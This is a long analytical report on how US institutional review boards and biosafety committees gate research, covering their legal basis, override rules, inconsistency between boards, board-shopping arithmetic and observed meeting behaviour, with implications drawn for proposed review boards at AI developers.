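# Institutional review boards and biosafety committees as research gatekeepers, and what they imply for review boards at AI developers

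## How the committees work and what they have the power to stop

In the United States, a researcher who wants to test a drug on people or put new genes into a virus usually needs a committee's permission first. An institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on people. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews laboratory work with engineered genetic material and, at many institutions, other biological hazards. Both review the study's written plan, called a protocol. The university, hospital or company doing the research usually runs the committee or hires one. Federal agencies require the approval, write the rules for giving it, and can withdraw funding from those who go without it, but they leave the decision to the committee.

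Institutional review boards and biosafety committees have served as delegated gatekeepers for about fifty years, and there is now a good deal of evidence on when they stop work and when they don't. That evidence bears on the newer idea that companies developing artificial intelligence should submit training runs or product releases to a review board. In both settings the issue is gating authority, which is the power to keep work from starting or continuing rather than the power to advise on it.

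### Two origins

The legal basis for IRBs came out of the Tuskegee syphilis study. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to record the natural course of syphilis in hundreds of African American men, with and without the disease. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the investigators did not offer it to the men with syphilis until an Associated Press article about their mistreatment appeared in 1972, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which required any organisation that applied to the federal health department for money for biomedical or behavioural research on people to set up an IRB. The Act also created a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (protecting people from harm and weighing risks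 against benefits) and justice in who bears the burdens. In 1991 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and other agencies adopted a shared regulation, the Common Rule, which they revised substantially in 2017.

IBCs grew out of concern about genetically engineered organisms. Biologists learned in the early 1970s to splice genes from one organism into another, and in 1975 a group of them met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss the hazards. The next year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, published its Guidelines, which created the IBC. According to a company blog post, Granted's *NIH Wants to Retire the Rulebook Biology Has Used Since 1976* (2026), the fear behind the Guidelines was that no one knew what would happen if an engineered construct escaped.

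The IRB's authority comes from a statute and a regulation, while the biosafety committee's comes from the NIH Guidelines, which are terms the NIH attaches to its grants.

### A drug trial before an IRB

When a company wants to try a new drug on patients at a university hospital, the company is the sponsor and the physician who runs the study is the investigator. The sponsor must file an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before anyone tests the drug on volunteers, and the investigator must submit the protocol and related documents to an IRB. The FDA's IRB regulations for such trials are similar but not identical to the Common Rule, and both apply if the trial also receives federal money. The details below come from the Common Rule.

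An affiliated IRB belongs to the university, hospital or company whose research it reviews. An independent IRB is separate from the institutions that conduct or sponsor the research, but the client whose study it reviews usually pays for the review. By 2021, independent boards handled nearly half of investigational-drug research. When a trial runs at several hospitals, one IRB can decide for all the sites, and since 2020 federally supported multi-site studies within the United States have generally had to use a single IRB.

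An IRB has at least five members. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires that they include one member whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are not, and one who has no other tie to the institution and no close relative there. Four of five members can therefore be employees of the hospital whose trial they are reviewing. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. This rule covers individual members' conflicts but not the hospital's own stake in the trial, which every employee on the board shares to some degree.

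The board must review a drug trial at a convened meeting, because the trial involves more than "minimal risk", the level of harm people ordinarily face in daily life or in a routine examination. A majority of members must attend, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. On a board of five, three members are enough to hold the meeting, and if only three attend, two of them can approve the trial. The board can consult outside experts on a drug its members do not understand, but the experts cannot vote.

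To approve a study, the members must find that its design keeps risks to subjects as low as reasonably possible and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge. They must also find that subjects are selected fairly, that the investigator will seek and document informed consent, and that, where appropriate, there are adequate plans for monitoring safety and protecting privacy. They should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, so an IRB may refuse a trial because it endangers the patients in it, but not because the results might later endanger other people. Anyone who wants to use the IRB as a model for reviewing a technology that affects the wider public must address this exclusion, because it rules out the harms that such a review would be meant to assess.

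The board then approves the research, requires changes as a condition of approval, or disapproves it. If it disapproves, it must give written reasons and let the investigator respond. These duties make refusal a little harder than approval, as does the rule that only a convened board can refuse. The chair or an experienced member can review alone in some categories of minimal-risk research and for minor changes to approved studies, but can only approve or ask for changes.

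The board continues to oversee a trial after approving it. The investigator must clear any change to the protocol with the board before making it, unless subjects face an immediate hazard, and the institution must have procedures for reporting unanticipated problems to the board and to the government. The board also reviews the trial at least once a year, or more often if the risk warrants it, in a process called continuing review. The 2017 revision dropped this requirement for most minimal-risk studies and for studies that have reached data analysis or routine follow-up, although FDA still requires yearly review of product-related studies that go through expedited review. Between reviews, the board may observe the research or the consent interviews, or send someone else to do so.

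Several parties can halt an ongoing trial. The IRB can suspend or terminate its approval if the investigator doesn't follow the IRB's requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm, and it must promptly report its reasons to the investigator, the institution and the responsible agency. Hospital officials can stop the trial on their own authority. The head of a federal department that funds the trial can end that funding if the institution has materially failed to comply.

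### An engineered virus before an IBC

Suppose a virologist at a university with NIH grants for genetic engineering wants to put a few gene segments from H5N1 bird flu into a milder laboratory strain. She makes the first risk assessment, proposes a containment level, and submits a protocol to the university's IBC. In the current Guidelines, dated April 2024, NIH sorts microbes into four risk groups. Agents in the lowest group do not cause disease in healthy adults, while those in the highest are likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no treatment. Laboratories have four biosafety levels, the fourth being the strictest. This scheme gives her and the committee little more than a starting point, and NIH concedes in the same document that risk assessment is "ultimately a subjective process".

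The default for her experiment is an enhanced version of biosafety level 3. The IBC may accept level 2 if its risk assessment supports that and the virus has first been granted an exclusion under separate federal rules for dangerous agents. NIH advises the committee to consider whether tests in at least two animal species, such as ferrets and mice, show that the new virus replicates less and is less virulent than its H5N1 parent. NIH is not entirely consistent about who decides. In an August 2026 table comparing current and proposed rules, NIH (2026) states that an IBC needs NIH's approval before lowering containment for any project. Much of the committee's work consists of deciding under what conditions an experiment may go ahead, and it often refuses by requiring a better laboratory than the investigator has.

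The researcher may not begin an experiment until the biosafety committee has approved both the risk assessment and the containment level. The experiment counts as begun when someone introduces the engineered molecules into an organism, a cell or a virus.

The committee makes the final decision only for a middle band of experiments. If the virologist wanted to make her H5N1 virus resistant to antiviral drugs, she would need the approval of the NIH Director, or of the federal office that regulates the most dangerous agents, as well as the IBC's. For a class of work that can be done at the lowest containment level, the investigator files a registration form when the work starts and the committee reviews it afterwards. Some experiments are exempt from the Guidelines altogether, though an institution may still tell its researchers to register them, as Kennesaw State University's *Classification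 Summary Page for NIH Guidelines* (2021) does.

Institutions can also widen the committee's remit. Ohio State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) e-Protocol Guidance* (2023) requires an IBC protocol for work with human blood, tissue and cell lines and with human pathogens, engineered or not. In addition to these institutional rules, the White House issued a government-wide policy in July 2026 that restricts experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

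NIH has also drafted a replacement for the Guidelines, open for comment until 19 October 2026. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would require an IBC to have at least five members with suitable expertise. Two of them would represent the surrounding community and have no connection with the institution apart from their seat, whereas an IRB needs only one outside member. Approvals would last up to three years, with periodic checks during that time.

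Once work has begun, anyone may report a breach of the current Guidelines to NIH and the institution. The institution, generally through its IBC, must then take "appropriate action" and send NIH a full report. NIH can suspend, limit or end funding.

### The clause on which a refusal rests

If the IRB refuses the drug trial, the hospital's president cannot overrule it, even if the hospital was counting on the sponsor's money. Under section 46.112 of the Common Rule, officials of the institution may review research that an IRB has approved and forbid it because of cost, reputation or any other proper reason, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB". FDA's version, in eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution*, has the same wording. Section 46.113 extends the board's authority to research that has already begun by giving it the power to suspend a study.

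This clause lets a committee made up largely of employees bind their employer. Without it, the president could treat the IRB's opinion as expert advice and weigh it against the revenue. It is unusual for an organisation to accept such a constraint, which helps explain why the rule has to come from outside.

The clause has at least three limits. First, it protects the board's decision but doesn't stop officials from choosing the board's members. Second, it refers to approval by "an IRB", not by the board that refused. Read literally, a second board's approval would lift the bar, although for federally supported research the institution would need an agreement in place to rely on that board. Third, the clause covers only research that falls under the rule. Agency heads have the final say on whether an activity does, and they can waive the rule for whole classes of research.

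NIH's proposed rules are less explicit about the powers of IBCs. They require the committee's approval before research begins and make the investigator responsible for waiting for it. But the sections on the duties of institutions and committees don't explicitly bar officials from overriding a refusal, as 46.112 does, or give the committee the power to suspend a project. One can infer from the approval requirement that officials may not overrule a refusal, but the bar would be firmer if NIH wrote it down.

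### Where the power comes from, and where it ends

Most of these refusals have force because federal funding comes with conditions. An institution that wants federal money for research on people must first assure the government in writing that it will follow the Common Rule. For each non-exempt study, it must certify that an IRB has approved the protocol, and the study may not start until the funding agency has received that certification. Federal money may not be spent on human research that doesn't comply with the rule, and an agency can consider an institution's past failures to comply when it applies for more funding.

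NIH's funding conditions reach further than the Common Rule's. The Common Rule applies study by study, so a university that takes federal money for one project need not apply the rule to a privately funded one, though some choose to. Under the NIH Guidelines, once a university accepts NIH support for any work with engineered genetic material, all such work there must comply, whoever pays for it. If one privately funded laboratory breaches the Guidelines, NIH can withdraw its grants from every other laboratory at the university doing such work, or require the whole university to get NIH approval for it in advance. Colleagues who have nothing to do with an experiment therefore have a reason to care whether the committee reviewed it.

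FDA's power over research comes from its control over products. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States without the agency's approval, so it has to run its trials by the agency's rules. Those rules require IRB review whether the money comes from NIH, a charity or the company itself.

Federal rules require IRB review only for research that has federal funding or tests a regulated product, such as a drug or device. GAO gives the example of a new surgical technique studied with a private organisation's money, which meets neither condition, so the surgeon has no federal duty to ask an IRB. Many hospitals would require review anyway, but a hospital can waive its own requirement, so the board's refusal would hold only as long as the hospital chose to enforce it.

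The gap in biology is wider. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) finds that federal policies and guidance generally do not cover privately funded research. The exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates a list of especially dangerous microbes and toxins and is the only part of the biosafety system with its own legal penalties. A company with no NIH ties that uses its own money to engineer a virus not on that list usually has no federal obligation to consult an IBC, though state or local law may fill some of the gap. The Common Rule likewise does not cover a software company's self-funded experiments on its users unless a federal agency supports or regulates them.

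### Five conditions for a gate

The law governing IRBs and IBCs suggests a test for whether a board has the power to block work. The test is a list written for this report, and no regulation contains it.

1. The work may not start without the board's approval. A board that hears of a project after the start must undo something that people have already paid for and want to finish.
2. No one inside the organisation can overrule a refusal. If someone can, that person makes the decision and the board advises them.
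3. The board has the information and the skill to judge. Members who cannot tell a dangerous protocol from a safe one will let both through or stop both, and their veto protects nobody.
4. Someone detects work that bypasses the board. Where skipping review goes unnoticed, only the people willing to ask will ever hear a refusal.
5. Someone outside the organisation punishes the bypass. The organisation itself may have gained from the work, which gives it a motive to forgive.

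A board that fails either of the first two conditions is only advisory. Examples include an outside expert whom an IRB invites to a meeting and a company ethics committee that sends recommendations to the chief executive. The same committee can be a gate for one project and not for another. An IBC is a gate for the H5N1 experiment, but it fails the first condition by design for the low-risk work that investigators register on the day they start. The hospital board that reviews the privately funded surgical study may meet both conditions for years because of hospital policy, but may no longer do so when the hospital badly wants to approve a particular case.

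The drug trial best meets the conditions. Regulations secure the first two, that a board's approval must come first and that officials may not override it, and FDA and the funding agencies back the fifth. For the third, that members understand what they approve, the rules provide for a mix of members and for consultants, but the board depends heavily on documents the investigator wrote. The fourth, that someone would notice a study that never reached the board, depends on investigators reporting on themselves and on sparse inspections. The HHS office that enforces the Common Rule aims for three or four routine visits a year. The text of the regulations can't show whether the third and fourth conditions are met in practice.

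## Studies in which many committees judged the same protocol

Giving many review boards the same protocol is one way to check whether their members can judge it. If the members are competent and work from the same regulation, the boards should mostly reach the same verdict.

Researchers have seldom sent one protocol to many boards as a deliberate test. Most of the evidence comes from studies that ran at many hospitals when each hospital's IRB still reviewed the protocol separately, and some of the investigators counted what the boards asked for. According to Rice (2011), in *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research*, Greene and Geiger collected 40 journal articles and six other reports on such reviews and found vastly different requirements from board to board. Investigators who got quick, uniform approvals had less reason to write a paper about them, so the published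 cases probably overstate the usual disagreement. Most of the better-documented cases also involve low-risk research, so they are better evidence of how boards treat harmless studies than of how they treat dangerous ones.

### Risk category and type of review

McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues surveyed the 42 centres taking part in a single genetic study of cystic fibrosis (*Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study*, 2003). The boards at the 31 centres that replied rated the study's risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven boards gave it expedited review, in which the chair or an experienced member decides alone, and 24 sent it to the full board.

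The type of review affects which decisions are possible, as well as the board's workload. A lone reviewer cannot refuse a study, so at seven of the 31 centres the person who judged the cystic fibrosis protocol could try to stop it only by referring it to the full board.

*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes an even wider spread of decisions on one observational study, which went through review at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs primary care clinics. One site exempted the study from review, 10 gave it expedited review, 31 required full review and one rejected it as too risky. Federal rules allow but do not require expedited review for a study of this kind, so the 31 full reviews broke no rule, but the exemption is harder to reconcile with the rejection.

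Boards sometimes agree, but they can share a view of a study's risk and still run very different procedures. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed a quality improvement study through 14 IRBs, of which 12 used expedited review and two held a full meeting. In another study, all 14 boards that Petersen and colleagues dealt with judged the research to be minimal risk, but Petersen still complained to the trade press about how rigorous a process the study had to go through (Relias Media, *Quality improvement study hampered by IRB concerns*).

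A more recent comparison, *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* (2024), covers PARITY, an international clinical study that recruited hospitals in low- and middle-income countries. Full board review was required at 47 of 62 sites, and 44 of 60 boards waived the requirement for patients' consent. Boards granted this waiver at 82% of the sites that joined the study and 47% of those that did not. Other obstacles may explain some of the gap, such as legal review, which sites that did not join required more often. But the gap suggests that a board can keep a study out of a hospital without refusing it, by attaching a condition that the investigators can't meet.

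### Consent forms, revisions and delay

Boards differed most visibly over paperwork. The 31 cystic fibrosis boards required between one and four consent forms for the same study, and 15 required at least two. Ten did not require the children's assent. This difference is substantive because it determines whether anyone asks a child before enrolling them.

Rice, an anaesthesiologist who argues that IRBs drive researchers towards animal experiments, describes two further cases. He had reason to choose ones that make IRBs look bad, but the numbers come from other people's studies. Schneider and colleagues submitted a study of the quality of cancer care to 65 institutions after the IRBs of Harvard, RAND and the National Cancer Institute had approved it. Twenty of the local boards required changes to the protocol, and 35 required changes to the consent form. Six required the patient's doctor to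 give active consent before the researchers could contact the patient, which severely limited recruitment. In a trial of a treatment for Parkinson disease, Ravina and colleagues found that 76% of the changes to the consent form consisted of the institution's standard language. Local review led to no substantive change in the protocol and cost more than $100,000.

The Veterans Affairs study's results look more like those of the Parkinson trial. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, but only 12% wanted any procedural or substantive revision. Most of the rest wanted different wording in the consent document. Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286.

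*Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (Silberman and Kahn, 2011) notes that researchers count such delay as a burden when it does nothing to protect participants. By that standard most of the rewording was a burden, but the doctor's-consent rule may not have been, since some patients would rather not hear from a stranger about their cancer. Investigators also cause some of the delay. In the study that Patel and colleagues followed, the boards took 14 days on average to approve, after the local investigators had taken 45 days to submit.

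### Approval itself

These comparisons provide little evidence about how boards choose between approving and rejecting a protocol, because nearly every board eventually approved. The best test of approval decisions comes from animal research. In the United States, researchers need approval from an Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee to experiment on animals, much as they need an IRB's approval for research on people. Most members of both kinds of committee are employees of the institution.

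Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, drew a random sample of 50 committees that review animal research. Each committee submitted three animal behaviour protocols it had recently reviewed, and a second committee from the sample then reviewed them afresh. The two committees' verdicts were statistically unrelated. They differed on 118 of the 150 protocols, and when one committee disapproved a protocol, the other had usually approved it.

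The lack of correlation is slightly weaker evidence against the committees than it seems. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) reports that the committees had approved 98% of their own protocols. Two per cent of 150 is three refusals, too few to show whether a second committee would refuse the same protocols.

The difference in severity is more revealing. The second committees withheld or deferred approval for most of the protocols that the first had approved. Plous and Herzog also report that reviewers found 61% of the protocols hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about why the experiment needed those animals. Hansen and colleagues, who include staff of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, see in such results a bias towards approval on committees dominated by animal researchers. That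 may be right, but differences in how the committees worked could also explain the gap. The home committee could ask the investigator to clarify the protocol, and it probably knew the laboratory. The second committee had only the document, and its decision didn't affect whether the experiment went ahead. The design can't distinguish leniency towards colleagues from better knowledge of their work.

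The reviewers in this experiment also scored each protocol on several dimensions. Varga (2013) points out in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* that they disagreed significantly on all of them except expected pain. Pain was the dimension for which they had detailed written categories. Varga also describes an earlier experiment by Dresser (1989), who gave four invented protocols to 32 committees. The committees broadly agreed on the need to refine the procedures to reduce pain and distress, but agreed much less on how to assess whether a proposed experiment justified using animals at all.

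So committees seem to agree more on how to make an experiment less harmful than on whether it should happen, which a board must decide before it can refuse. They may disagree partly because members have no shared idea of what they should assess. A 2025 review of the research, *How animal ethics committees make decisions*, finds that members were less likely to discuss whether an experiment was scientifically valid, and that several countries, including the United States, do not require committees to assess validity. A committee can't easily weigh an experiment's harm against its benefit without asking whether it will produce a usable result.

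In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) discussed NeurIPS, a large artificial intelligence conference that had begun to require a statement on the social consequences of each paper. They reasoned that if IRB decisions vary this much on a well-defined matter, such as a study's effects on its participants, people reviewing social impact would have to work to be consistent. A board asked whether an AI model is safe to release would face a vaguer question than an IRB does. The pain result suggests that such a board would do better with written categories than with a general instruction to weigh risks and benefits.

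### The case for letting boards differ

Local review is meant to produce some variation. In Relias Media's *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials*, Marjorie Speers, who then led the body that accredits research protection programmes, distinguishes necessary variation, which reflects the different patients institutions serve, from unnecessary variation, which arises when boards are unfamiliar with the regulations and how to use them. She considers disagreement about exemption and expedited review mostly unnecessary.

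Differences between local populations probably don't explain why the boards disagreed. The Parkinson boards mostly inserted their institutions' stock language, rather than asking for changes that fit their own patients, such as a translated consent form or extra safeguards where many patients are poor. The cystic fibrosis centres treated people with the same disease, and it is hard to think of a local fact that would make the same genetic study minimal risk in one city and high risk in another. For years, Christopher Robertson's IRB let him tell research subjects how much he proposed to pay them. When he moved to the University of Arizona, his new IRB forbade this as "undue influence", though people in Arizona are presumably no more easily swayed by money than people elsewhere.

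Local knowledge is a more plausible reason for requiring a patient's doctor to consent first, or for the PARITY boards' refusals to waive consent, because doctor-patient relations and laws differ from place to place.

The other defence is that reasonable people disagree about ethics. This fits Dresser's result well, since whether some knowledge about behaviour is worth the suffering of 40 rats has no technical answer, and two conscientious committees could disagree about it. It fits less well with disagreement about whether a protocol is understandable or whether a study qualifies for exemption. Supporters of this defence also tend not to mention that if a sound committee could reasonably have decided the other way, a refusal mainly reflects the committee that issued it, and the applicant has reason to ask another.

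### The arithmetic of board shopping

Board shopping means taking a protocol to a new board after a refusal, or choosing in advance the board most likely to approve it. The Common Rule's bar on overruling an IRB prevents neither practice, because another IRB's approval can lift the bar.

Suppose that each board is fairly good at catching a serious flaw in a protocol and would approve the flawed protocol only 20% of the time. If the sponsor can go to five boards in turn, and their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. To bring that chance back down to 20%, as with a single board, each board would have to approve such protocols only about 4.4% of the time.

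Independence is an extreme assumption. Members of different boards have similar training and read the same guidance, so a flaw that is obvious to one board is likely to be obvious to the next. In a simple model of this overlap, all boards give the same verdict on some share of flawed protocols and decide independently on the rest. If that share is half, the sponsor's chance over five boards is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 67%, or about 44%. If the boards always agree, the chance stays at 20% however many the sponsor tries.

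| Boards tried | Independent verdicts | Same verdict on half of protocols | Always the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 34% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 55% | 20% |

Consistency therefore matters for security as well as fairness. If the boards in two systems have the same error rate, the system whose boards disagree more will let more bad work through. The animal committees' verdicts were unrelated, so they look worryingly close to the independent column. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with seriously flawed protocols and a large sample of IRBs, so we can only guess where IRBs fall in the table.

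The calculation also assumes that the sponsor tries boards at random. If four of the five boards approve flawed protocols 10% of the time and the fifth approves them 60% of the time, the average is still 20%, but a sponsor who knows the boards' reputations can go straight to the fifth and have a 60% chance of approval on the first attempt. An independent board funded by fees has a commercial reason to tolerate a reputation for leniency. University researchers have less freedom to seek out a lenient board, because their institution usually decides which boards it will rely on. Under the single-IRB requirement, a federally supported study no longer receives 43 separate verdicts, but someone still has to choose the board.

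In 2002 the US FDA asked for comments on a possible rule to address board shopping, which would have made sponsors and investigators tell a board about any earlier board's review. It dropped the idea in 2006 after concluding that board shopping, if it happened, was not a big enough problem to justify a rule. It isn't clear how anyone could have known how common the practice was, because a board that never hears about earlier refusals can't report them, and a sponsor who has shopped successfully has little reason to say so. In most research there is still no general federal duty to disclose earlier reviews.

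Some invented but moderate numbers illustrate the value of disclosure. Suppose one protocol in ten is seriously flawed, and each board approves 90% of sound protocols and 20% of flawed ones, independently of other boards. About one in 40 of the protocols that a first board approves is flawed, compared with about one in six of those that a first board refuses and a second approves. The second board would surely want to know whether another board had already refused the protocol.

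The same numbers also support allowing second opinions. Sound protocols are so much more common than flawed ones that they make up slightly over half of those the first board refuses, and a ban on going to another board would stop them too. Requiring disclosure of the first refusal is milder, because the second board can read the first one's reasons and disagree. Disclosure might also make the second board too deferential, so that it repeats a mistaken refusal. On balance, the case for disclosure looks stronger than FDA judged it to be, at least where the first board has written down its reasons, as the Common Rule already requires when a board refuses a protocol.

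Disclosure does not stop a sponsor from picking a lenient board at the outset. Preventing that would require either fewer boards to choose from or a public record of how each one decides.

### Which committee was right

Disagreement does imply a minimum error rate if each protocol has one correct verdict. The two reviews differed on 118 of the 150 animal protocols, so at least one verdict on each of those 118 was wrong. That makes at least 118 of the 300 verdicts mistaken, or 39%. But reasonable committees can differ on some of those protocols, so the premise doesn't hold for all of them.

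This lower bound on mistakes does not show which committees made them. The home committees may have approved bad experiments, or the second committees may have objected to good ones they didn't understand. Likewise, the one Veterans Affairs site that rejected the observational study may have been overcautious, or it may have noticed a risk to patients that 42 others missed. Counting votes can't show which boards were right, because boards that share a blind spot will make the same mistake. The 14 boards that all called Petersen's study minimal risk were consistent, but the comparison doesn't independently check whether they were correct.

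Data on what later happened to the subjects would be better evidence, but there is very little. Varga found 19 empirical studies of animal ethics committees, only a handful of which looked at outcomes of any kind, mostly approval rates and whether researchers complied. She concludes that almost nothing is known about how well the committees protect animals. Comparing verdicts could measure accuracy as well as consistency if the researchers knew the right verdict beforehand, and the surest way to know it is to write a flaw into the protocol themselves.

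## Observation of committee meetings, and the charge of rubber-stamping

Critics who call an IRB a rubber stamp mean that it approves whatever researchers send it. The simplest test is to count the protocols the board refuses, though a fairer count would include those it changes and those that researchers withdraw after it objects. Ideally, the test would also measure how much more likely the board is to stop a dangerous protocol than a safe one, since a board that is equally likely to stop either is a rubber stamp whatever its refusal rate. People who study IRBs seldom know which protocols were dangerous, so they have mostly counted decisions, recorded meetings and interviewed members.

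### How often boards refuse

IRBs almost never refuse a study outright, but they rarely approve one exactly as submitted. Laura Stark, a sociologist who observed three boards for her book *Behind Closed Doors*, said in an interview that boards approve studies with modifications about 95% of the time (Rubenstein, 2012, *5 Questions With . . . Laura Stark on Human-Subject Regulations*).

The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* includes several older counts, but without enough information to judge the quality of each study. The most detailed is by Chlebowski (1984), who followed one teaching hospital's board for 12 months. The board received 168 new protocols. It approved 28% without comment and 64% with comments, and deferred the other 13. Researchers revised and resubmitted nine of the deferred protocols, which the board then approved. They dropped the other four, so about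 2.4% of the new protocols did not go ahead, even though the board formally disapproved none.

Boards seem to have become more active since the system began. When Barber and colleagues surveyed 300 biomedical boards in 1969, 34% had never changed or rejected a project, which is the closest any count comes to showing rubber-stamping. Gray and colleagues studied 61 institutions in 1974–75 and found that boards had asked for changes or more information in half of all projects and approved 44% as they stood. Boards appear to intervene less in low-risk fields. In a 1987 survey of political science departments, Cleary counted 159 protocols cleared without change, 22 cleared after changes, and none refused.

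### Reading a low refusal rate

Outsiders can't tell from a board's refusal rate how well it catches dangerous protocols, because they don't know how many it received. A board that refuses 2% of protocols may be catching every dangerous one if 2% are dangerous, but if 10% are dangerous, it is letting at least four-fifths of them through.

Much of the filtering also happens before anyone votes. At a health institute described in PRIM&R's *How Instituting a Formalized Pre-IRB Review Process Improves IRB Review Outcomes*, staff used a checklist to screen each protocol for ethical problems as well as missing paperwork before putting it on the board's agenda. Stark advises researchers to talk to the board's administrators before submitting. A protocol that would have failed in its first draft can therefore reach the meeting in a form the board is happy to approve.

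Other studies never reach the board. Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members from 34 institutions for *The Ethics Police?*. One said that some faculty avoid studying vulnerable groups so as not to face the board, and gave schoolyard bullying as an example of something nobody could study. If a researcher drops a study for this reason, the board has in effect stopped it without leaving a record. This deterrence could stop reckless studies as well as useful ones, and a count of the board's decisions would include neither.

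Better records would include the protocol as first drafted, what the staff and the board demanded, and whether the researcher complied or gave up. *Metrics on HRPP Performance*, which gives the accreditor AAHRPP's figures for 2023, covers review times, staffing, budgets, audits and unresolved complaints, but its list of contents does not include refusals or withdrawals.

Another approach is to re-examine approved protocols. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a federal panel, did this with 125 studies that government departments had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. At least two people rated each study from 1 (no ethical concerns) to 5 (serious concerns). They gave 14% of the studies a 4 or a 5, and all of those involved more than minimal risk. The panel reviewed only documents and deliberately chose many radiation studies, so 14% is not an estimate for research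 in general. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that a lack of troubling proposals explains why boards reject so few.

### What boards talk about

For *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule* (2012), Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded 20 board meetings at 10 leading academic medical centres between 2006 and 2009, covering 104 protocols. The researchers read each protocol's application, noted which Common Rule criteria it did not adequately address, and checked whether anyone raised those criteria at the meeting.

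| Criterion | Applications that left it open | Of these, board did not discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of subjects | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Risks compared with benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Keeping risks low | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protecting vulnerable subjects | 55 | 7 (13%) |

Informed consent got far more attention. Boards discussed it in 102 of the 104 reviews, and in 92 they questioned or asked for changes to the consent arrangements.

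The figures on risk and benefit are the most serious, because approval is supposed to rest on comparing the two. Only 13 of the 104 applications made that comparison adequately, and boards discussed it in 39 of the other 91 cases. In the remaining 52, half of the total, the comparison was neither adequate in the application nor discussed at the meeting. In *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* (2012), Lidz explains that members often take the benefit for granted and assume that research is a good thing. He concedes that it is hard for an IRB to judge whether a study will teach anyone anything.

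A board that doesn't discuss an issue has not necessarily neglected it. Members may have satisfied themselves while reading the papers at home, and *Institutional Review Board Assessment* notes that a lack of discussion may only mean that the proposal is conventional. Staff may also have dealt with the issue earlier, though Lidz's team, after interviewing staff about their work, still thought that the committee itself should assess these matters. Lidz called the discussions he heard thoughtful and serious, but said they sometimes left things out.

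The sample probably makes IRBs as a whole look better than they are. It includes only boards that agreed to be recorded, and people tend to behave better when they know they are being recorded. Stark told Inside Higher Ed that the first six boards she approached turned her down. Less is known about the commercial boards that now review so much drug research. When a research team asked to observe or interview such boards between 2015 and 2017, the four largest all declined.

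### Who speaks, and how boards reach agreement

Many boards have 15 or more members, well above the federal minimum. Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012), in *The Silent Majority*, studied meetings at eight of the 25 medical centres that receive the most NIH money. The chair and the primary reviewers (the members assigned to present a protocol) contributed substantially, while the other members said little. Candilis and colleagues infer that smaller boards might do the work equally well.

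That inference holds only if the quiet members have no effect. A reviewer may prepare more carefully because a dozen colleagues will be listening, and a member who says nothing can still vote no. But the finding is relevant to whether a board has the skill to judge what it approves. If a board of 15 relies on the chair and one or two reviewers, and none of them understands a particular hazard, the other members are unlikely to make up for it.

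Members from outside the institution are among those who seldom lead a review. *The Participation of Community Members on Medical Institutional Review Boards* (Lidz, Simon and colleagues, 2012) reports on recordings of 17 meetings that such members attended and interviews with 15 of the members. They were more active when they had no assigned role, and then they talked mostly about what the consent form disclosed. Lidz and colleagues conclude that these members offered a non-scientist's view of the study more than they represented a community. That view is useful, but their comments add to the attention that consent already gets.

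Boards nearly always vote unanimously. The sharpest dissent Stark saw was an abstention, and Chlebowski's board was unanimous in 97% of cases. Stark thinks this reflects genuine agreement rather than indifference. In her account, members arrive with disagreements and resolve them by trying to persuade one another, each drawing on their own expertise. The outcome depends a good deal on whom the others accept as the expert.

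Votes may also be unanimous because some members keep quiet about a colleague's work. *From anonymity to "open doors"* quotes an interviewee who recalled a scientist, new to the board, who was appalled by a colleague's poorly thought-out protocol but would not approach him about it outside the meeting. The board "just kind of limped along with it". Since persuasion and reluctance can both produce unanimous votes, an observer has to judge from what members say. Stark's reading carries some weight because she observed many such discussions, though at only three boards.

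She also saw members use small clues to judge the researcher as well as the research. They worried about spelling mistakes because someone careless in an application might also be careless with a dose. This is sensible enough, but it favours people who write well or have an office to write for them. Boards also compared new protocols with cases they had handled before, so each was most alert to the kinds of problems it already knew. A board that works this way would have little to guide it when someone proposes an experiment unlike any it has seen.

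### How members see their own power

Many of the people who can veto research told Klitzman that they had little or no power. They said they were only following the regulations or helping researchers through them. The chair of a social science board said that it could tell a researcher not to do a study, "but we've never done that". A member of another board called that board powerful, citing the number of consent forms it sent back.

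Klitzman doubts that boards merely apply rules, since different boards apply the same rules differently. A veto can also have great influence without anyone using it. A researcher who can't start without approval will usually accept the board's changes, even ones that seem pointless, because arguing takes longer than complying.

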